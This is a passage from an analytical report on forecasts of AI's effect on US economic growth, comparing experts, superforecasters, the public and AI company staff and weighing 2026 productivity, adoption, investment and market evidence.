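The higher chance of rapid progress adds a tenth of a point in the first row and 2.4 points in the last. Cunningham's explanation therefore fits people who already believe that very capable AI would transform the economy, because their growth forecasts depend almost entirely on whether such AI arrives. Someone who doubts that such AI would transform the economy has little reason to change a growth forecast after hearing that AI is improving faster than expected.

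The survey may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent could picture AI that barely qualifies while another pictures AI far beyond that. Each scenario combines office work with robots, and many respondents wrote that they expected faster progress in thinking tasks than in physical ones. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because most people who departed from the scenarios did so in the same direction.

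Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts about AI's abilities, adoption and effects. Disagreement between experts accounts for about a sixth of the variation in the growth forecasts.

### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who helped write the 2026 survey, spent about twenty years testing experts' forecasts before he studied superforecasters. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported on 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. They made about 82,000 forecasts, typically by giving probabilities to three outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

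The average expert did about as well as random guessing, and worse than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the recent trend. Events that the experts called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people forecasting outside their field, much as Wise found for old technology forecasts. Accuracy fell the further ahead experts forecast, and was close to chance at five years.

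Tetlock found that how experts reasoned mattered more to their accuracy than what they knew. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained events with one big idea. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field, where they knew enough to explain away any evidence against their views. The finding is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AI must bring explosive growth, or that growth always returns to 2%.

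The IARPA tournament, which began in 2011, gave a more hopeful result. Some amateurs forecast better than others, and the best of them stayed good from one year to the next. But most of the questions were about events less than a year or so away. The superforecaster label therefore shows skill at short-range questions, which is different from forecasting growth over fifteen years.

In 2023, Tetlock and colleagues published some evidence on longer periods, using forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Expert knowledge can help over decades on some questions, but nobody knows whether AI's effect on growth is one of them.

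### Who was right about AI progress

In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject specialists forecast threats to humanity, including AI, which allows a direct comparison of the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and four of those 38 concern AI. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome.

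| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performance at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

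The superforecasters and the specialists both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate every time. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters gave a probability of 2.3%, for a Brier score of 0.95 (lower is better), and the specialists gave 8.6%, for a score of 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Over all 38 questions in the same tournament, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Specialists were more optimistic about both AI and climate technology, but their optimism made them more accurate only on AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the specialists' overestimate was about twice as large.

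Individual specialists and superforecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or continuing the trend. The median of many forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but no better than continuing the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. US growth also changes slowly, so the result supports forecasts near 2% for the next few years. It is less useful for judging whether AI could break the trend, because a trend rule misses such breaks.

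The institute also found no link between the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. If the same is true of economic growth, the accuracy scores available by 2030 will be little help in judging whose forecasts for 2041 are right.

### How forecasts moved in 2026

The monthly panel shows forecasters catching up with AI progress and then falling behind again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. It included a question about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR, which runs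 the test, reported a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The panel also forecast artificial general intelligence, defined in the survey as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, so the overall chance by 2039 is about 20%. Superforecasters' median date was slightly earlier, 2047. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected, so the group slowest to see AI progress in 2022 is no longer more cautious than the experts.

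Experts and superforecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's importance. They rated it on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. In 2026 experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, and another 35% chance of reaching 9 or 10.

The panel gives AI a one in three chance of mattering as much as agriculture, yet its median growth forecast for the late 2040s is only 3.0%. This is partly because a median ignores the size of unlikely outcomes. But the typical expert on the panel also saw only a 10% chance that growth in that period would exceed 6%. The experts must therefore think that AI could transform society without rapid GDP growth, a pattern Cowen found when he compared life in 1870 and 1920.

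### What the public expects

For their economic scenarios, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI will match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, and how long workers who lose their jobs to it will take to find new ones. They didn't ask respondents to forecast economic growth.

Respondents' answers varied widely. 52% expect that by 2030 AI will be able to run a small online business with no employees. 39% expect it to be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then, while 40% say it never will. About 30% think AI will save no time even on tasks that suit it, and 49% think it will at least halve the time. The median respondent expects a displaced worker to need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with about three months for an ordinary job search.

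Putting the typical answers from Korinek and colleagues' survey into the economic model produces growth of 5.4% in 2030, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum summarizing Anthropic's work. The public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast 2.4% for the same period. The samples were different and surveyed months apart, but that can't plausibly explain a gap of three points. Karger and colleagues' respondents typed in a growth rate next to a chart of past growth. Korinek and colleagues' respondents answered questions about AI, and the model turned their answers into a growth rate that few had considered.

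The same people would probably be surprised by the growth their answers imply. Either they overestimate AI's abilities and use, or the model overestimates the growth these would produce, or their direct forecasts stay too close to past growth rates. The surveys can't show which explanation is right. Anyone who cites the public's expectations should say how the researchers asked about them.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of AI experts. Only 21% of the public think AI will be good for the economy, compared with 69% of the experts. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports particular concern about younger people and entry-level jobs. These answers concern whether AI will be good or bad, so they are weak evidence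 of how much growth people expect. Someone can expect both a booming economy and fewer jobs, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

### What AI company staff expect

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's staff mostly the same questions. According to the Korean summary, 1,334 answered, and they largely agreed with the public about what AI can already do but disagreed about nearly everything else.

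| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts the time for a task by three quarters or more (people who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Average share of their own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Growth in 2030 that the median answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

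The staff's answers imply faster growth than the 15.4% reached in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Different beliefs about how much time AI saves account for the largest part of the gap between the groups.

The growth figures can't test Cunningham's view that the two groups differ over AI and not over economics, because the researchers put both groups' answers through the same economic model. A separate question about unemployment gives better evidence. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Staff and the public therefore seem to reason alike about jobs, though they might still disagree about growth.

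### What each group knows and misses

Staff at AI companies see new systems before anyone else and use them all day. The 2022 tournament suggests that people close to AI forecast its abilities better than outsiders. Their weakness as forecasters is that their workplaces are very unusual. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents there worked six times as many hours as employees. Few hospitals or building firms have enough suitable tasks to use AI agents that much.

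People are now the bottleneck even at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees in nontechnical jobs would need half their working week just to read everything their AI agents produce. This fits Jones's argument about weak links, although the company still writes more code and closes more sales per person than before.

People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey by METR (2026), workers typically said that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, up from a factor of 1.3 a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, probably because they knew of earlier tests in which people had misjudged their gains. When METR looked at what some of the most enthusiastic respondents had produced, their claims seemed too high. Anthropic staff's belief in large time savings is the main reason their answers imply 17.1% growth, so it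 is the part of their forecast that most needs outside evidence. Employees of AI companies also gain financially if investors share their expectations.

Economists know how much else has to change before a technology raises output, and their account of past delays is accurate. But they have a poor record of predicting changes in productivity growth, as Rivlin admitted. Their AI forecasts may also have stayed too close to past trends. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey's charts of past growth could have pulled every group's answers towards it. The panel's economists thought rapid AI progress was twice as likely as the main survey's economists did, yet both groups forecast 2.5% growth for 2030. The panel may have judged that AI's effects will take more than four years to arrive, but anchoring on past growth could produce the same forecast.

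Superforecasters are good at giving sensible probabilities on short-range questions, and they change their minds. Their average rating of AI's importance on Silver's scale rose by 0.39 points in nine months, twice the increase among experts. They usually start from base rates, which works well when the future resembles the past, as it does most of the time, but led them to nearly rule out the Olympiad result.

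Members of the public were the least accurate group in the 2022 tournament, where a typical educated participant did worse than 97% of the superforecasters and specialists. In the 2026 survey, more than a third of the public's growth forecasts for 2030 contradicted themselves, and the researchers left them out of their analysis of disagreement. Workers know what their own jobs involve, though they can't judge well how good AI will be in 2030. They estimate that AI will be able to do 28% of their work by then, which is between the exposure figures of Acemoglu (20%) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model (40%). Their estimate comes from people describing thousands of real jobs, not from a language model rating a list of tasks.

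It makes sense to ask each group about what it knows. AI experts can best judge what AI will be able to do, workers how much of their job that covers, and economists how long firms will take to reorganise. Superforecasters can then check whether the resulting probabilities are too confident. Combining many people's forecasts usually improves accuracy, but it can't correct an error they all share. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% and the specialists' 8.6% were both too low, so any average of them would have been too low as well.

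## What the evidence up to the end of 2026 can decide

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have four years of data to compare with the forecasts. Most forecasts for these first years are close together, even though they differ widely for 2041. Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.06 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model puts AI's contribution at 0.01 points in 2025 and 0.09 in 2027. Economists who compare AI with electricity expect little productivity gain at first, or even a dip, while firms reorganise. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios barely differ until after 2027. The exception is Epoch AI's GATE model, whose default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which nobody now expects.

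### Productivity since 2019

US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau had first estimated 3.6%. The revision raised estimated growth over the full year from 2.1% to 2.4%, a change almost five times the effect Acemoglu expects from AI in a year.

Since the end of 2019 output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity growth is back near its long-run average, and the dispute is about why. Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, conclude that most of the pickup came from causes older than generative AI and that AI's effect on total productivity is still small, but they think large and lasting effects are likely later. The pandemic also makes the starting point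 unreliable. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) attributes most of the jump and fall in productivity during those years to measurement effects, such as changes in the mix of people at work.

In March, Imas (2026) wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision to the data showed signs of gains from AI, although he and Moll think double-digit growth is very unlikely. Erik Brynjolfsson also thinks the gains have begun, but he told Fortune that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

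Brynjolfsson's colleague Daniel Rock says in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a blog post by a co-founder of their consulting firm, that the gains probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s and that generative AI is too new to show up in them. If so, AI has raised productivity growth and Carollo and colleagues are still right about generative AI.

The sceptics have the better argument about timing, because hardly any firms used generative AI when productivity growth picked up. Korinek and colleagues estimate that even in mid-2026 AI did or assisted with only about 1.4% of American work. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns that the optimistic reading already affects policy. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office added an AI adjustment to its baseline for the first time, so its budget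 projections now include gains that nobody has clearly measured.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses since September 2023 whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In November 2025 it broadened the question from use in producing goods or services to use in any business function, so the table's figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

| Period | Question | Businesses using AI |
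|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Late 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| Late September 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

The first two figures come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026), and the May figure comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The other two come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's chart of the same survey.

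The U.S. Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a national chain as one business each, which makes AI look rarer than it is in large workplaces. Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI by October. Willison also found that the bureau changed its question again on 19 October. Because of an executive order, it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this used to be called AI. Another break in the series would make the best public measure of adoption much less useful.

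Most of this use is light. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, reports that 57% of the firms using AI at the start of 2026 used it in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

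The same executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That is about seven times Acemoglu's annual figure and close to the middle of the published range. Firms have forecast their own adoption well. Federal Reserve (2026) staff noted in April that, at the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and that adoption in June matched the plans. The productivity forecast deserves less trust, because executives can't control whether the software they buy will work.

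Another survey of American executives, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found that executives report larger gains than they can measure. They attributed their gains mainly to innovation and higher demand, not to lower costs. If the executives are right, Acemoglu's formula leaves out much of the benefit, because it counts only cost savings on existing tasks.

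Effects on jobs are also small. The Census Bureau asked firms how AI had changed their total employment over six months. Tabarrok reports that in winter 2025–26, 2.3% said it had raised employment, 2.0% said it had lowered it and 95.7% said it had made no difference. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Carollo and colleagues find some effect on workers early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations.

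### Building data centres and using AI

AI raises GDP in two ways that forecasters need to distinguish. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, even if nobody ever uses the computers. Firms that use AI to produce more with the same people and equipment add to GDP for as long as they keep doing so. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity are about the second effect.

So far the first is much easier to see. Wachter and Wachter add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

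| Year | Capital spending | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (companies' and analysts' forecasts) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

These are worldwide totals and include some spending unrelated to AI, such as warehouses. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a narrower figure of 1.4% of US GDP for data centres, hardware and networks in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5%.

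Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, it adds about 1.2 percentage points in 2026 and one point in 2027. If spending then stayed at 3.4% of GDP, it would add nothing, and if it fell back to its 2025 share, it would subtract about 2.2 points. These figures do not subtract imports, although GDP counts only what a country produces and many of the chips come from abroad. Business Today estimates the contribution at 1.39 points over the year to September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). That is slightly more than the total worldwide increase in the five companies' spending, so the estimate probably does not subtract imports either.

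Epoch AI thinks official statistics also understate US growth. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has other companies make them, and the statistics miss most of the income it earns this way. Epoch AI estimates that this omission has lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could reach 2 points by 2028.

The building boom itself affects prices and jobs. Carollo and colleagues find that the prices of memory chips and software have risen enough to increase overall inflation. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that employers blamed on AI and 319,000 new construction jobs at data centres. Neither number measures how using AI affects employment, because employers choose what reason to give for layoffs and the construction jobs end when the data centres are finished.

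A surge of investment can also raise output per hour, because each worker has more equipment. RAND warns that such a rise can be misleading about the long run and recommends TFP as the better test. In September 2026, TFP had not visibly surged and unemployment was steady at 4.1%, according to 赵's Chinese account of a discussion at Harvard, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*. In that discussion, Anthropic's Peter McCrory attributed the missing gains to the cost of reorganising firms, the usual J-curve argument. He also estimated that current models, used as people now use them, could add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if the gains spread through the economy over a decade.

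### Why small effects fit several views

A rough calculation with Korinek and colleagues' numbers shows why today's data say so little about 2041. Take the 1.4% of work that involved AI in mid-2026, suppose that AI makes that work 35% more productive (0.30 in logarithms, their figure for the modest scenario), and multiply by labour's 60% share of costs:

0.60 × 0.014 × 0.30 = 0.0025, or about 0.25%

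Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.07 points a year, almost exactly what Acemoglu expects. Yet the same model produces growth of 15% in 2029 if AI's share of work rises to 30%. An economist who expects very fast growth should therefore still expect almost no effect in the 2026 productivity figures. Weak figures for that year are evidence against forecasts that put the acceleration before 2027, but not against very fast growth later.

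Statistical noise also makes it harder to detect an effect. If productivity growth in a typical year is about 1.5 percentage points above or below its trend, the error in an average over *n* years is about 1.5/√*n*. An effect can be distinguished from noise once it is twice that size.

| AI's addition to yearly growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points (CBO) | 900 |
| 0.5 points | 36 |
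| 1 point | 9 |
| 3 points | 1 |

National productivity data can support a small forecast like Acemoglu's only by ruling out larger ones. That takes about a decade for an effect the size of electricity's and a year or two for double-digit growth. These estimates are optimistic, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI.

Surveys of AI use can distinguish between the views sooner. In the substantial scenario, the share of work done with AI has to rise about ninefold by 2030, and firms and workers can report that rise years before it shows up in GDP.

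### Two bets

MacAskill's side wins its bet with Moll's if US real GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out three separate bets at four-to-one odds. MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each stake $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins as soon as the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a quarterly figure that meets the threshold, but if the first figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bureau's third estimate decides the outcome. The stakes rise with inflation, and MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

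In November, EconoTimes reported different stakes for the bet, $80,000 and $20,000, but the same odds. It also placed the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. Neither Patel nor Hanson appears in the August document, but they may have joined later.

The threshold is very high. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4% in the year to the start of 2030, which after allowing for population growth would be so close to 15% that the third estimate would have to settle the bet. Moll would still win if growth were 12% a year from 2030 to 2033, which would be the fastest peacetime expansion in American history. The official figures decide the bet even if they come to understate growth by two percentage points, which Epoch AI thinks is possible.

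The bet's odds imply a 20% chance of fast growth, but only roughly. If the fast-growth side wins, its members will be much richer, like everyone else, so the money will be worth less to them. No third party holds the stakes, so they also have to trust the losers to pay. Both problems make the bet less attractive to them, so they presumably put the chance well above 20%.

Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon $400 (Marketplace, 2025) that output per hour in private nonfarm business will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon said growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, which made 1.8% look ambitious. Current data put the 2010s average at about 1.5%, so the target was easier than either man thought.

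Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, so for him to win it needs to grow by only about 0.8% a year from now to the end of 2029, roughly half the pace of the 2010s. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus put his chance of winning at 66%, in the question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*. That looks too low, and only 14 people contributed.

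Winning the bet would not show that Brynjolfsson was right about AI. He expected AI to speed up productivity growth, but the bet counts growth from any cause, and if Carollo and colleagues are right, most of his lead has other causes. Gordon would still have been wrong about the pace of growth.

### What investment, share prices and interest rates imply

Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres are also making a forecast. Wachter and Wachter try to infer it by calculating how much more productive AI must become for the spending to break even. In their model, the amount of equipment that AI firms want rises in proportion to their productivity. For example, a firm with $100 of equipment might spend $28 a year replacing what wears out. If its productivity rises 2.7-fold, it wants $270 of equipment. To get there in one year, it must spend $170 on additions and $28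 on replacements. The total of $198 is about seven times its usual spending. The five companies' spending rises sevenfold from 2022 to 2027, and Wachter and Wachter's more detailed model also gives a 2.7-fold rise in productivity.

That jump adds 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030, or about 1.2 points a year, which is similar to the peak effect of electricity or computers and many times what Acemoglu expects. The paper's larger results depend on further jumps of the same size. Wachter and Wachter give each of two later years a 50% chance of one, and the extra growth by 2030 could then reach 58 points, or about 12% a year. They chose 50% to represent complete uncertainty, so the spending itself supports only the 5 points.

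For the years after 2030, the paper uses the value of the stock market, which implies about a 4% chance of another jump each year, or about a 36% chance of at least one between 2031 and 2041. The abstract gives expected long-run growth of about 7% a year. In the body of the paper, cumulative extra growth by 2050 is 30% on the moderate path and 200% on the most extreme one, or about 1.1% and 4.7% a year.

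All this assumes that the companies are right. Telecommunications firms also invested heavily in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt when demand fell short. Companies may also spend to avoid losing customers to rivals, which can make sense for each firm even if the industry as a whole loses money. The 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's estimate, since no company had published one. Still, managers who are spending this much have more at stake than most forecasters, and their spending is hard to reconcile with an effect as small as Acemoglu estimates.

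Share prices are only an indirect guide to how likely investors think an AI boom is. A boom that pushed down wages would be a disaster for many households, and they might pay extra for AI shares as insurance against it. Prices would then be high even if investors thought a boom unlikely.

Interest rates could help show whether markets expect transformative AI, but the effect may be too small to detect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push rates up. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term rates were too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI. Wachter and Wachter's results weaken that argument. In their model, investors expect faster growth but are also much less sure about the future, which makes safe assets more attractive. The two effects nearly cancel,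 so the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three. A half-point rise is hard to distinguish from other movements in interest rates.

Financial markets react strongly to AI news, but data on output and jobs show little sign of a transformation. In July, Federal Reserve staff (2026) proposed watching whether this gap closes. It could close because markets react less strongly or because the data start to show a transformation.

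### Readings that would separate the views

The table gives values that would fit each view. The figures for work done with AI and for the labour share come from Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios. The others are rough thresholds based on the published forecasts.

| When | Reading | AI adds little | Like electricity or computers | Double-digit growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 | Productivity gain that executives report over three years | Well under 1% | About 1.4% or more | Many times 1.4% |
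| Start of 2030 | Share of people's work done with AI (1.4% in mid-2026) | Up to 4% | About 12% | About 30% |
| Start of 2030 | GDP growth in 2029 | Up to 2.4% | 3% to 5.5% | Above 10% |
| Start of 2030 | Fall in workers' share of income because of AI | Under 1 point | About 4 points | About 15 points |
| End of 2035 | Growth in output per hour, average for 2027–2035 | 1.5% to 2% a year | 2.5% to 3.5% | Above 5% |
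| End of 2035 | Real GDP as a multiple of 2026 | About 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.5 | Above 2 |

On the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, workers' share of income was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But the share was already falling before AI could have had much effect, so a further fall of a point or two would not prove that AI was the cause.

Individual forecasters have also given dates. EconoTimes reports that the labour economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession, which would put the economy in the middle column. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said US GDP could reach that level under conditions like a technological singularity. Reaching it from about $31.5 trillion in 2026 would take growth of roughly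 9% a year before subtracting inflation.

Adoption data also give a date for the productivity boom Goldman Sachs forecasts, since its economists found that past booms began when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. The Census Bureau's figure for AI adoption rose by 7.3 points in the eleven months to early October 2026. At that pace it would reach 50% around the end of 2029, and most of a ten-year boom would fall before 2041. But the figure includes any firm that used a chatbot once in two weeks, a much weaker test of adoption than rebuilding a factory around electric motors. If half of firms use AI in 2030 and productivity growth is still below 2%, forecasters will have to decide whether the boom is late or adoption was the wrong measure.

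Some combinations of results would count strongly against a particular view. Acemoglu allows for one or two years of very fast productivity growth by 2034, so one such year can't refute his forecast, but four years above 3% with TFP also rising would. If AI does 12% of the country's work in 2030 and TFP growth has not changed, the forecasts in the middle column are too high, because their formula turns that much use into a gain of about 3%. The main test of the fast view is whether growth speeds up as AI's share of work rises. Ordinary growth in 2035 would rule out the scenario in which AI does everything within five years, but not Erdil and Besiroglu's slowest path to full automation, which takes 30 to 40 years.

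When the investment boom ends and spending on data centres stops rising, GDP growth will fall by a percentage point or more, whatever AI is worth to the firms that use it. If output per hour keeps growing by 2.5% or more after that, the gains are coming from the use of AI, but if growth falls back to 1.5%, the earlier gains came mostly from construction.
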